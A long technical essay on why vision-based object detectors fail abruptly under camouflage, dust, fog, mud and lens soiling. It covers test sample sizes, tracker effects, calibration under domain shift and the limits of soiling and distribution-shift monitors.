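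People also had a wide lead in an older comparison, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018). It tested twelve kinds of alteration, most at seven or eight levels, and collected 82,880 answers from people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. People held up much better than three networks of the time against noise and blur, but only slightly better against low contrast, the change most like haze. In strong noise, one network labelled almost every picture a bottle. Tests should plot misnamings like these on a separate curve.

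More recent human data cover only one level of occlusion, so they don't give a curve. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) asked 165 people whether two pictures showed the same kind of object. Participants were right 93.0% of the time with nothing in the way and 85.5% when stripes in the background's colours crossed the first picture. The loss is larger than it looks because guessing alone gives 50%. If people guess whenever they don't know, they knew the answer 86% of the time without stripes and 71% with them. A tester has to allow for guessing before comparing people's curves with a detector's.

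Averaging can also hide sudden failures. If the system stops detecting one truck at 20% cover, another at 30% and so on, average accuracy falls gradually even though the system lost each truck abruptly. The average falls steeply only if the system loses many objects at nearly the same severity.

### Does pass/fail scoring create the drop?

An abrupt drop in recall may result from using a fixed score threshold, even when the detector's scores change gradually. Suppose the scores of 100 similar trucks fall steadily from 0.70 to 0.30 as a net covers them. With a threshold of 0.5, recall drops from 100% to zero as the scores pass 0.5. mAP averages over all thresholds, so it should decline more smoothly.

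The drone study reports recall and mAP on the same videos, and averaging mAP over IoU thresholds doesn't remove the steep decline. The usual, averaged form of mAP falls even earlier than recall. By a density of 0.07, it has lost 67% of its clear-video value, while recall has lost 58%. The looser version of mAP, which accepts any box with an IoU above 0.5, has lost 47%.

The pedestrian tests fit the objection better. mAP declined as cover increased, while the share of pedestrians found mostly held steady until about half of the body was hidden. This is probably because mAP also falls when boxes fit badly, which can happen long before a detector misses the person. So mAP is a smoother measure partly because it also measures how well boxes fit. It still involves pass/fail decisions, since a box either counts or doesn't at each IoU cutoff.

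So the objection can be correct about what happens inside a detector, but the drop is still real for the user, because a car either brakes for a pedestrian or doesn't, and an operator either sees a box on the screen or sees nothing. The objection is still a good reason to record the raw scores alongside recall. If recall is 95% but most of the trucks score between 0.50 and 0.55, a small further drop in scores could make the detector miss most of them.

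### How many trials each point needs

A detector that finds 10 out of 10 covered trucks may have a true recall well below 100%. With a recall of 75%, it would still find all 10 about 6% of the time. Supporting a claim of at least 90% recall with 95% confidence requires at least 29 independent trials with no misses. A detector with 90% recall passes n such trials with probability 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 29. For 95% recall, the same calculation with 0.95ⁿ gives 59 trials.

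| Claim, with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed if one miss is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of at least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Recall of at least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Recall of at least 99% | 299 | 473 |

The tester has to choose the column before the test. If someone plans 29 trials, gets one miss and then adds 17 more, the detector has had two chances to pass, and the 95% confidence no longer holds.

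Good detectors can also fail a test that allows no misses. A detector with a true recall of 95% has only a 23% chance of finding all 29 trucks, so it will usually fail to show that its recall is at least 90%. A buyer who can run more trials should allow a few misses.

The middle of the curve needs a different calculation because the aim there is to estimate recall, not to prove a minimum. With recall near 50%, the margin of error is about 18 points either way for 30 trucks and about 10 for 100. Thirty trucks are enough to show a drop from 90% to 10%, but leave much uncertainty about where the fall starts.

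### Why video frames don't count separately

Video seems to solve the problem of numbers, because ten seconds at 30 frames per second gives 300 pictures. But they all show the same truck under the same net in the same light. If the detector misses the truck in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. Statisticians estimate the number of independent trials that such a group is worth as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

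where n is the number of frames and r is the correlation between their results, from 0 to 1. With 300 frames and a correlation of 0.5, the video is worth about 2 trials. With a correlation of 0.9, it is worth about 1.

The drone study's dataset has 280,067 marked drones but only 318 videos, 91 of them for testing. Its reported margins of error come from training the detector three times, so they don't include the effect of filming different videos. The detector scored 69.8 mAP on validation clips cut from the same videos as its training clips and 56.7 on videos not used in training. The drones in the new videos were slightly larger on average, which should have made them easier to detect, so at least part of the gap is probably due to the validation clips showing the same scenes as the training clips.

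Results change from one frame to the next. *Albireo* (2026), a paper on a system for detecting objects in video, uses the term "detector flicker" for cases where a visible object briefly falls below the confidence threshold, for example because of partial occlusion or blur. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) measured something similar in drone video, using models that label every pixel. Between consecutive sampled frames, 16% to 29% of the pixels changed label, depending on the model. The researchers corrected for camera movement in one model and found that it explained only part of the change.

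Flicker means the frames aren't perfect copies of each other, but they still aren't independent. It also affects what a recall figure means in use. With a recall of 80% over 300 frames, the detector might miss a truck in every fifth frame, and software that stores recent detections can often fill those gaps. It might instead miss the truck for two seconds straight. The tester should report the longest gap for each truck as well as the recall.

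For the sample-size table, each video should count as one trial, and the rule for when the detector has "found" the truck should be set in advance, such as detecting it within the first second. Separate videos may not be independent if they show the same truck on the same afternoon. Twenty-nine such videos support a claim about that truck in those conditions, but a claim about trucks in general needs videos with different trucks, sites, days and net arrangements.

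## Why many objects can be lost at once

A fixed threshold can turn a steady decline in scores into a steep fall in recall. The steepness depends largely on how much the objects vary in the amount of evidence each can lose before its score drops below the threshold.

### Objects with similar margins

A detector computes a raw score, which can be any number, and converts it to a confidence score between 0 and 1, commonly with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the raw score. An object's margin is how far its raw score lies above the level at which the detector would miss or misname it. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, that level is a raw score of 0, so a truck with a confidence of 0.95 has a margin of about 3, and one with a confidence of 0.65 has a margin of about 0.6.

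The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose the margins of bare trucks follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of s, and every 10% of cover takes 0.6 off each truck's margin. The share of trucks that the detector still finds is then

Φ((3 − 0.06c)/s),

where c is the percentage covered and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations from its mean.

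| Share of truck covered | 0% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very similar trucks (s = 0.3) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 50% | 2% | 0% |
| Fairly similar trucks (s = 0.75) | 100% | 99% | 95% | 79% | 50% | 21% | 1% |
| Very mixed trucks (s = 2) | 93% | 82% | 73% | 62% | 50% | 38% | 18% |

The average margin falls in a straight line in all three rows, but recall drops from 90% to 10% over about 13 points of cover for the very similar trucks, 32 for the fairly similar ones and 85 for the mixed ones. In the middle row, the first 30 points of cover reduce the average margin by 60% but lower recall by only 5 points. The next 30 reduce the margin by the same amount and lower recall by 74 points.

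This model would explain why some tests find gradual declines. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that its four detectors all lost mAP consistently as severity increased, and does not mention a sudden drop. Its test mixed several types of damage and used COCO, a collection of images of everyday objects of many kinds and sizes. Margins in such a test probably vary widely, so averaging would hide any abrupt loss within one kind of object. The drone study used one kind of object and one kind of fog, and the model predicts a steep fall under those conditions. The two tests also differ in other ways, so the contrast is weak evidence at best.

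The model also assumes that the same amount of cover affects every truck equally. If the effect of each 10% of cover varies between trucks with a standard deviation of 0.2, the 90-to-10 range in the middle row roughly doubles, from 32 points to 63. Crews who hang their nets differently would produce this kind of variation, but an even haze over trucks at the same distance would produce much less.

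To check whether similar margins are the cause, a tester can record the raw score of the best box on every truck, including boxes below the threshold, at a few mild levels of cover. If the average margin falls from 3.0 with no cover to 1.8 at 20% cover, a straight line through those points reaches zero at 50%. The spread of the margins gives a rough estimate of the range of cover over which most detections will be lost. The real decline may not be straight, but the tester can use the estimate to decide where to test at closely spaced levels.

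### A few parts that carry most of the score

The example spreads the evidence evenly over the truck. Suppose instead that a truck has ten visible parts of equal area, which together add 6 to the raw score, and that a detector needs 3 to detect it. One detector gets 0.6 from each part. Another gets 4 from the front of the cab and about 0.2 from each of the other parts. Both give a bare truck a margin of 3.

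If a net covers only the front of the cab, the first detector still has a margin of 2.4, but the second drops to −1 and misses the truck, even though 90% of it is visible. If the net covers five other parts instead, the second detector keeps a margin of about 1.9, while the first drops to zero.

Researchers call reliance on a feature that works in the training pictures but fails elsewhere "shortcut learning". Training reinforces any feature that separates the classes, so a detector that can tell two trucks apart by their grilles gains little from also learning their wheel spacing. The shortcut can even be something in the background.

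A detector that relies on a shortcut loses each truck abruptly, but it loses many trucks at once only if the same part is covered on all of them. If the detector relies on the cab and nets are placed at random, each increase in netting would cover the cab on a few more trucks, and average recall would fall gradually. Mud from the wheels, however, tends to reach the lower body first on every truck, so a detector that relies on the wheels could lose a whole convoy within a few kilometres of wet track.

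Stein and colleagues attribute part of the damage from domain shifts to visual shortcuts, but they didn't cover the vehicles one part at a time, so their results don't show which parts matter. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* attributes its model's steep drop in accuracy beyond 50% cover to a similar cause, the loss of most of the appearance that distinguishes the object. The model judged the direction of 44.0% of objects correctly when a black rectangle covered 70% of the bounding box, and 63.0% on another test set with 60% to 80% occlusion. The cover in that other set may have left more of the useful parts visible, although the two tests may also measure cover differently.

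The direct test is to hide equal areas of the truck one at a time and record the change in raw score. If hiding the grille lowers the score by 4 and hiding any other patch of that size lowers it by 0.2, the detector is relying on the grille as a shortcut. The tester should also photograph the same truck on unfamiliar ground, because covering parts of the truck cannot reveal a dependence on the background.

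### Cover that adds edges

A camouflage net hides parts of the truck and adds hundreds of short lines and small shadows. The early layers of a network respond to edges wherever they occur, so these lines produce additional features. Some may resemble foliage and raise the score for background, while others may resemble parts of a different vehicle. The truck's margin over other labels shrinks because there is less evidence for the truck and more for a competing label.

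The best evidence for this comes from Gijzen and colleagues' maps of the regions that influenced their model. The grey, leafy and rubble covers in these maps had the same shape and hid the same pixels of the car, so missing information can't explain why the leaves and rubble influenced the model more than the grey patches did. The maps don't show how many errors this caused.

In the margin illustration, misleading edges would make the fall both earlier and steeper. If each 10% of plain cover lowers the margin by 0.6, and the misleading edges of leaves lower it by another 0.3, the detector loses half of the trucks at 33% cover instead of 50%. For s = 0.75, the 90-to-10 range shrinks from 32 points to 21.

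Dust can add misleading detail as well. In *AegisBench*, simulated smoke and dust at the highest severity left almost the same overall contrast, but one detector had a recall of 39.1% in smoke and 5.8% in dust. The dust was brown, varied differently across the picture and included coarse grains close to the lens. Any of these could explain the lower recall, and the benchmark didn't test them separately. A tester could do so by adding only the grain, then only the colour. For nets, a tester could compare a real net with a grey patch of the same shape.

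### Normalisation set on clear pictures

Haze and darkness change the whole picture, so they can make every object in it harder to detect at the same time. Some of this effect may come from normalisation, which many detectors apply between layers to keep their internal numbers in a workable range. For each feature, the detector subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. Batch normalisation, a common form, estimates both from the training pictures and keeps them fixed after training.

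Suppose that on clear pictures a feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, and its value at a wheel is 18. The normalised value is (18 − 10)/4 = 2. In haze, the feature's mean falls to 6, its standard deviation to 2, and its value at the wheel to 10. The wheel stands out from its surroundings as much as before, since (10 − 6)/2 is also 2. But the network still uses the stored mean and standard deviation from clear pictures, which gives (10 − 10)/4 = 0. If the next step passes on only positive values, as in many networks, the wheel's signal is lost, and so are the signals from the wheels of every similar truck in the picture.

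Networks that compute means and standard deviations afresh from each picture, including most transformers, shouldn't fail in quite this way. For networks that store these values, a tester can run the detector on a few hundred dusty pictures to recalculate them, change nothing else, and measure recall on new dusty pictures. If recall rises from 40% to 70%, the mismatch between the stored values and the dusty pictures caused at least 30 percentage points of the loss. The mechanism is plausible, but there seems to be little published evidence from this test on camouflage nets, dust or mud, so its share of the loss is unknown.

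A change that affects the whole picture, such as darkness, can make a detector miss every object. In *AegisBench*, cutting the light to about a twenty-second of its original level reduced three detectors of different designs to zero recall on both datasets, while rain reduced their recall by at most 11% on one of those datasets. In a test on 300 real night images, only 2 of 759 people were detected. A lower threshold wouldn't have solved the problem, because mAP, which doesn't depend on a single threshold, also collapsed. Fixed normalisation may have contributed, but so may noise, which the simulation increases as the light falls.

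### Several mild problems together

Problems that each look harmless alone can together use up the margin. For the fairly similar trucks in the earlier example, a light net, thin dust and a dirty lens might each reduce the margin by 1.2.

| Conditions | Average margin | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 100% |
| Any one | 1.8 | 99% |
| Any two | 0.6 | 79% |
| All three | −0.6 | 21% |

The reductions in the margins add up when the conditions are combined, but recall near 100% doesn't reveal this. Someone who tested each condition alone would see recall fall by about 1 point each time and might expect about 98% with all three.

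In practice, the drops in score may not simply add up. A net and dust together can remove both the outline and the fine texture, which can lower the score by more than the two separate drops combined. The effects can also overlap, as when mud on the lens blocks a part of the truck that the net already hides and so lowers the score very little further. To find out, the tester should compare the drop in raw score under two conditions at once to the sum of the drops under each alone. Comparing recall instead would mix this interaction with the effect of the bell curve's shape.

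*Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023) describes a larger test of models that name what is in a picture. The researchers train on clear pictures and on pictures with one of six kinds of damage, then test on 160 combinations of two to six kinds. They count different orders as different combinations, because blurring a noisy picture doesn't give the same result as adding noise to a blurred one. In the field, light leaves the netted truck, crosses the dust and then reaches the dirty lens, so anyone who edits test pictures should add the damage in that order.

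### From single frames to tracks

Many systems pass their detections to a tracker, which links detections of the same object across frames. *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) describes typical rules. A new detection starts a tentative track, which the tracker confirms only after several matches in a row and deletes at the first missed match. This prevents the system from displaying one-frame false alarms. After confirming a track, the tracker predicts the object's position through missed frames and deletes the track only after a set number of misses.

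Suppose a tracker confirms a truck after ten detections in a row and drops it after nine misses in a row. The table applies these rules to the fairly similar trucks, assuming that frames are independent.

| Share of truck covered | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection in each frame | 99% | 95% | 79% | 50% | 21% | 5% |
| Chance of confirming a new track in the first ten frames | 92% | 57% | 9% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
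| Chance that the next nine frames all miss a tracked truck | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 12% | 60% |

If a tracker needs ten detections in a row to confirm an object, a drop in per-frame detection from 99% to 79% cuts the chance of a prompt confirmation from 92% to 9%. Ten is a demanding requirement, and with three the chances would be 98% and 49%. The tracker can still confirm the object later, but at 79% per frame this takes an average of 46 frames, or 4.6 seconds at 10 frames per second. At 50% it takes about 2,000 frames, which is more than three minutes. A 5-second delay may be acceptable for a guard watching a gate but is often too long for a car on a highway.

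A truck that the tracker already follows is much harder to lose. When the truck is 50% covered, the detector misses it in every other frame, but the tracker fills the gaps and the operator sees a steady box. At 70%, the track is likely to end within seconds. The operator therefore sees hardly any change as detection gets much worse, until the truck disappears from the screen. A second truck that first comes into view at 50% cover may never appear on the screen, even though it looks the same as the first.

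Some trackers require a higher score to detect a new object than to keep following one they have already found. The tracker in *Motion-Aware Transformer for Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) requires 0.7 for a new detection but only 0.5 for an object it already follows. A truck scoring 0.6 would therefore appear on the screen only if the tracker was already following it. The tracker keeps a lost object in memory for up to 25 missed frames and then removes it permanently.

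Two experiments show how well trackers can compensate for missing detections. In one video from *Efficient Online 3D Multi-Camera Multi-Object Tracking and Pose Estimation* (2026), the average error in people's estimated body positions was 37.8 millimetres with all detections, 39.2 with 20% of them removed and 41.1 with half removed. Several cameras filmed the same people, so detections from one camera could make up for those missing from another. *Towards Accurate State Estimation* (2025) instead deleted every detection of chosen road users for 10 or 20 consecutive frames. Lengthening the gap from 10 to 20 frames lowered each of its own tracker's percentage scores by less than 2 points. But it deleted detections only for objects that reappeared after the gap, and the scores also include objects with no gap.

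During a gap in detections, the box on the screen is only a prediction. If a truck moving at 10 metres per second stops inside a dust cloud, a tracker that assumes constant speed will place it 20 metres too far ahead 2 seconds later.

### Why long gaps matter more than the average

Real frames aren't independent, which can both help and hurt detection. If the detector found 79% of the trucks in every frame and the other 21% in none, the tracker would promptly confirm 79% instead of 9%, but the operator would never see the rest.

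Correlation also makes long gaps much more common. Suppose a detector finds a truck in 80% of frames. If the misses are independent, about 1 gap in 400,000 lasts nine frames or more. If the misses come in runs that average 20 frames, about two gaps in three last that long. Recall is 80% in both cases, but the tracker almost never drops the truck when misses are independent and drops it repeatedly when they come in runs.

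A tracker can keep missing an object after the cause of the first miss has passed. In one video in *Benchmarking SAM2-based Trackers on FMOX* (2025), every tracker lost a falling object in a single badly blurred frame, and EfficientTAM also missed it in the next three frames.

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) calculates how likely missed detections are to create a hazard when a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h. The car's laser-based detector runs at 10 frames per second. The tracker drops an object after nine misses in a row, and another five frames without braking can make a crash unavoidable. The paper therefore treats an approach of up to 55 frames as hazardous if it includes 14 or more misses. If misses are independent from frame to frame, the probability of a hazardous approach is about 1 in 87,000 at a miss rate of 6.7% and about 1 in 490 at 11.0%.

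When the miss rate rises by a factor of 1.6, the hazard rises by a factor of about 180. At a miss rate of 21%, as in the 40% cover example, the same formula gives a hazard of 26%. These hazard figures are upper limits, because 14 scattered misses may never make the tracker lose the object.

But Salay and colleagues point out that independence is a poor assumption for misses of an unusual car, because a detector that misses it once will probably keep missing it. A truck covered by a net or mud is unusual in this sense. If 1 vehicle in 1,000 is so muddy that the detector never finds it, the overall miss rate rises only from 6.7% to 6.8%, but the chance of a hazardous sequence rises from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 1,000. An average over frames would hide almost all of that increase.

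In a driving simulation, the length of the gaps between detections affected collisions much more than the share of frames with a detection. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, had driving software follow another vehicle to a red light while they hid that vehicle from it at random intervals. Collisions became rarer as the share of frames with a detection rose to about 75%, but further increases made no difference. With short enough gaps, the car could avoid a collision even when detections were infrequent.

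Short interruptions can also be dangerous. In another of their scenarios, a pedestrian crossed the car's path. The system detected them in every frame, but the tracker often failed to link the detections. When this happened in about half of the frames, the software couldn't estimate the pedestrian's speed and didn't brake. It treats a vehicle straight ahead as an obstacle at any speed, but it recognizes someone walking in from the side as an obstacle only if it can predict their path.

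### Where real tracks fail

Crowded street scenes show the combined effect of the detector and the tracker. He, Yu and Wong (2026), in *GateTrace*, checked whether tracking systems recorded each pedestrian who crossed a virtual line in public test videos. One system, ByteTrack, gave these results on the two videos used to develop the method:

| Share of the person visible | 75–100% | 50–75% | 25–50% | Under 25% |
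|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossings recorded | 98% | 91% | 83% | 46% |

The loss is modest until three-quarters of the person is hidden, then large. The table has only four bands, so it can't show how abrupt the last drop is. On two more videos, with rules fixed in advance, ByteTrack and two other trackers using the same detector recorded 93% to 97% of the most visible crossings but only 19% to 33% of the least visible.

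He and colleagues replaced the detector's boxes with the correct ones to find out how much of this loss comes from the tracker. A tuned version of the system that had recorded 99 of the 180 least visible crossings then recorded 173. The tracker and counting rules worked well with good boxes, so most of the loss came from missing or inaccurate detections. However, the correct boxes include hidden parts of the body, so no real detector could be expected to match them.

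In another system, BASE, removing the checks that follow a possible crossing left most of the misses in place. It also lowered the share of reports that matched a real crossing on the reference list from about 96% to 77%. A buyer can run the same two tests on recorded video by giving the tracker perfect boxes and then loosening its rules. If only the perfect boxes help, tuning the tracker won't recover the missing objects.

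## Why the failure gives no warning, and what monitors can catch

He and colleagues could count the pedestrians their systems missed because they had a list of every crossing. An operator in the field has no such list. If a detector misses a truck under a net, the screen looks the same as it would for an empty road. If it labels the truck a bus, the operator sees a box with a score that may be high even though the label is wrong. In the Air Force test, the program's stated confidence was 90%, but most of its reports were wrong.

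### Misses leave no record

A miss "leaves no trace at run time", as *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* puts it, and most of a detector's reports can still be correct. In *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) trained a detector on one collection of street scenes and tested it on another. According to the summary in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, only 13.2% of its reports were wrong, but it missed 58.1% of the objects. Checking only the reported boxes would not have revealed the missed objects.

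Some missed objects have a box, but its score is below the threshold. With a threshold chosen on clear days to keep misses at or below 20%, the detector in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Lower thresholds brought misses back to 20% but raised false alarms to between 43 and 117 per picture. That is too many for anyone to work with, so in practice the low-scoring boxes stay hidden.

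### What calibration covers

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of reports that are correct. If a detector is calibrated, 90 of every 100 detections with a confidence of 0.9 should be correct, to use the example in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020). Here is an invented detector that looks for 600 trucks in clear air and the same 600 in dust:

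| Stated confidence | Reports in clear air | Correct | Reports in dust | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 380 (95%) | 100 | 70 (70%) |
| 0.75 | 200 | 150 (75%) | 100 | 55 (55%) |
| 0.55 | 100 | 55 (55%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |

The detector is perfectly calibrated in clear air, but in dust it is overconfident by 25, 20 and 15 percentage points. The usual summary, the detection expected calibration error, is the average of these gaps weighted by the number of reports in each, which gives 20%.

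That 20% leaves out the larger problem, which is missed trucks. The detector found 585 trucks in clear air and 165 in dust, but the 435 it missed do not affect the calibration error. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) explains that the usual measures are calculated only from correct reports and false alarms. According to *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues criticise this neglect of misses in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*.

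Correcting the scores can add misses. Suppose someone relabels the three groups in dust as 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40, which reduces the calibration error to zero. The last group now falls below the display threshold of 0.5 and is no longer shown. This removes 60 false alarms but also 40 correctly detected trucks. The detector is now perfectly calibrated but misses 475 of the 600 trucks.

### Why calibration breaks in new conditions

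A score can become misleading even if the detector hasn't changed, because calibration also depends on the pictures. Suppose that of every 100 boxes scoring about 0.9 on clear pictures, 90 contain trucks and 10 contain rocks. Camouflage nets then lower the scores of most of the trucks, so that only 18 still score about 0.9, while the rocks score as before. Of the 28 boxes that still score about 0.9, 18 are correct, or 64%.

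Scores can also become too low, which turns correct detections into misses. The survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that domain shift can make a detector overconfident or underconfident, and that the error can differ between classes and object sizes.

Two 2019 papers established the general problem for classifiers, which name what is in a picture without locating it. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) found that calibration tends to worsen as the shift grows, and that good calibration on ordinary test data doesn't ensure good calibration on shifted data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved that scaling up almost any input far enough brings a common type of network's confidence close to 100%. Far from the training data, such a network behaves like a straight-line function, so the gap between the score of its top class and the other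 scores keeps growing. High confidence is therefore no evidence that an input is familiar, but the proof is little guide to how often mud causes the problem, because pixel values have a maximum, which limits how far a muddy picture can be from the training data.

The size of the effect varies a lot. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a digit classifier had a calibration error of 1.5% on pictures like those it had trained on and 16.2% on another collection of digits. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) report the best recent figures for detectors in *Query2Uncertainty*. They used labelled clear pictures to correct the scores of a system that locates road users with six cameras, then tested it on pictures with ten kinds of artificial damage at three levels of severity.

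| Scores | Calibration error, undamaged | Calibration error, damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 8.6% | 13.0% |
| One correction for all classes | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Separate correction for each class | 3.0% | 7.4% |

On damaged pictures, the separate corrections still remove over 40% of the detector's error. Beemelmanns and colleagues describe the corrected detector as close to the uncorrected one on these pictures, but that is true only of the single correction. Correcting scores on clear pictures is therefore worthwhile, although the error more than doubles when conditions change. These figures are averages over all kinds of damage, so the error may be much larger for some kinds, and the tests include no camouflage.

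Correcting the confidence scores for the new conditions would require labelled pictures from those conditions. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that current methods for adapting to an unlabelled domain still use labelled pictures from the original domain.

### Why accuracy reports can hide a decline

The same shortage of labels makes it hard to measure accuracy in the field. Staff can check the boxes a detector reports, but this measures only precision. To estimate recall, they also have to search frames without any reports, which is slow. If 1 such frame in 200 contains a missed truck, reviewing 600 of them at random would turn up about three. Reviewers may also overlook well-camouflaged trucks, which would make recall look higher than it is.

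As with Tesla's overall crash rate, an average over all conditions can hide a collapse in one of them. Suppose 5% of the trucks a system encounters are in dust, and its recall is 95% in clear air and 80% in dust. Overall recall is 94.3%. If recall in dust falls to 20%, overall recall falls only to 91.3%, and a manager might put the drop down to chance. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* gives a real example with traffic pictures in fog, rain, snow and sand. With a single threshold meant to keep misses within 20% over all the pictures, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog. The miss rate in fog exceeded 20% in 98% of 200 random splits of the data.

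Tests in clear weather have a different weakness. Good detectors already score near the top, so their scores have little room to differ. The best edited pictures from Stein and colleagues raised the camouflage score by 13.1 points but the clear-weather score by only 1.1. A buyer who saw only the clear-weather scores would have considered the original and improved detectors nearly equal.

### Which monitors cover which problems

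A degradation monitor can warn of trouble without being given the true contents of the scene, but each type responds to different evidence. The table shows what to expect from each type, given how it works.

| Monitor | What it measures | Camouflage or mud on the object | Dust or fog in the air | Dirt on the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soiling detector | Dirt or water over parts of the picture | No | Only by resemblance to soiling | Yes |
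| Test for unfamiliar inputs | Distance from the training data | Sometimes | Often | Often |
| Disagreement | Differences between models or sensors | If one of them still detects the object | The same | The same |
| Detection count | Reports per minute against the usual number | If it hides many objects | The same | The same |

### Soiling detectors

Soiling detectors are the best documented of these monitors. *WoodScape*, by Yogamani and colleagues, defines the task as labelling a whole picture for the presence of opaque and transparent soiling. *SoilingNet*, from some of the same researchers at the car-parts supplier Valeo, reports results that look almost perfect. After training on pictures from a car's four outside cameras, the network recognised 29,333 of 29,354 clean pictures as clean.

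But 29,354 is exactly the number of clean pictures in the training and test sets combined, so the network had probably trained on most of them. Elsewhere, *SoilingNet* reports a detection rate of at most 58% for whole pictures, with 14% false alarms, which is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect result.

Moving a camera is also enough to cause domain shift in a soiling detector. A version of the monitor trained only on the front and rear cameras recognised 70% of the clean pictures from all four cameras. It was almost perfect on the front and rear views, so it must have recognised only about 40% of the clean pictures from the side cameras.

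A monitor that checks each tile of an image separately can show where the dirt is, so that the system can keep using the clean parts. *TiledSoilingNet* (Das, Křížek and colleagues, 2020) uses a 4 by 4 grid of tiles. From the paper's counts, the monitor flags 9.0% of clean tiles as soiled and passes 0.8% of soiled tiles as clean. It is less reliable at grading the dirt. It correctly labels 89% of tiles with opaque soiling, 70% of those with semi-transparent soiling and 58% of those with transparent soiling. It also often labels clouds and sun glare as opaque soiling.

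Labelling each tile by its largest class can also hide soiling. A tile that is 47% clean, 35% opaque, 13% semi-transparent and 5% transparent is labelled "clean" even though soiling covers 53% of it. Das and colleagues therefore also train the network to estimate how much of each tile each class covers. The estimates are typically off by about 10 percentage points.

Labelling every pixel gives still finer detail, and Beránek and colleagues reached 94.0% accuracy this way. They compare this with 87.4% for *TiledSoilingNet*, but they seem to have read its 4-by-4 grid as tiles of 4 by 4 pixels, and the two studies used different pictures. More usefully, they found that the public WoodScape files put frames from the same scene in both the training and test sets, so scores on that original split are probably too high.

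Pictures with artificial dirt can help train these monitors. *Let's Get Dirty* (Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues, 2019) added 8,000 artificially soiled pictures to 8,000 real ones, which raised the monitor's accuracy on real soiling from 73.95% to 91.71%. Ordinary alterations, such as flipping the pictures, raised it only to 78.20%.

A monitor may also cover only some kinds of blockage. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) presents a monitor for surveillance cameras that responds when something over the lens removes the texture from the picture, or when the brightness changes abruptly. It detected 66.7% of the events it was designed for and 1.6% of the others. It raised no false alarms in 9.09 hours of video, but a monitor that averaged one every three hours would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in a test that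 short.

Lens monitors are useful because a blocked lens can greatly reduce detection accuracy. In road tests for *VALISENS* (2025), a detector scored 65 mAP with a clear lens, 54 with a broken one and 28 with a leaf over part of it. But the amount of soiling doesn't determine how much accuracy is lost. In an example picture from Uřičář and colleagues, the software still detects a bus behind a water drop, but its labelling of the road surface in the same region fails.

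Broader camera monitors also detect problems in the air between the camera and the scene. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) describes one that covers twelve problems, including fog, glare and lens occlusion. It multiplies the factors for these problems so that one severe problem can dominate the result. For instance, if eleven factors are 1 and one is 0.1, a simple product is 0.1, while the average is 0.93, which looks healthy.

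### A camouflaged truck in a sharp picture

Suppose the lens is clean, the air is clear and a truck stands under a camouflage net at the edge of a wood. A soiling detector should correctly label every tile of the image "clean". The net is in focus and its contrast is normal, and its many small edges may make the image look sharper than one of a bare truck. The camera has recorded the scene well, but the truck is hard to recognise.

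Better training on lens dirt wouldn't help the monitor raise an alarm about a truck under a camouflage net. To do that, the monitor would have to distinguish a net over a truck from a net over rocks, which is the detector's own task. If it could do this better than the detector, the developers should use it as the detector.

A small target is even harder for the monitor to catch. *SoildNet* divides a picture of 1,280 by 768 pixels into 240 tiles, and a truck 100 pixels wide and 50 high touches only two to six of them. Even if the monitor mistook the net for grass on the lens, the share of soiled tiles would hardly rise, so an alarm based on that share would probably not go off.

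### Unfamiliar inputs, disagreement and falling counts

A test for unfamiliar inputs compares a new picture, or something in it, with the training data. The detector that Oksuz, Joy and Dokania built can reject a whole image in this way. Dust over the entire scene may trigger such a test, but a single truck under camouflage netting probably won't, because it changes too little of the picture.

Beemelmanns and colleagues instead test each candidate object. Their detector represents every candidate as 256 numbers. They fitted a statistical model to the numbers for objects that the detector had found correctly in training, then used it to rate how typical each new candidate is. The ratings fell as they made the test pictures artificially brighter, so the method responds to a shift. Using the ratings to adjust the confidence scores lowered the calibration error on damaged pictures only slightly,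 from 7.4% to 7.2%. They don't report how often a low rating coincides with a missed object.

This kind of test might give a netted truck a low rating, but it would probably give background low ratings too. Nearly all of the detector's 900 candidates per scene are background, so a low rating alone can't distinguish a truck under a net from a bush. The test also can't show whether something unfamiliar will impair detection, since a detector may work well under an unusual sunset.

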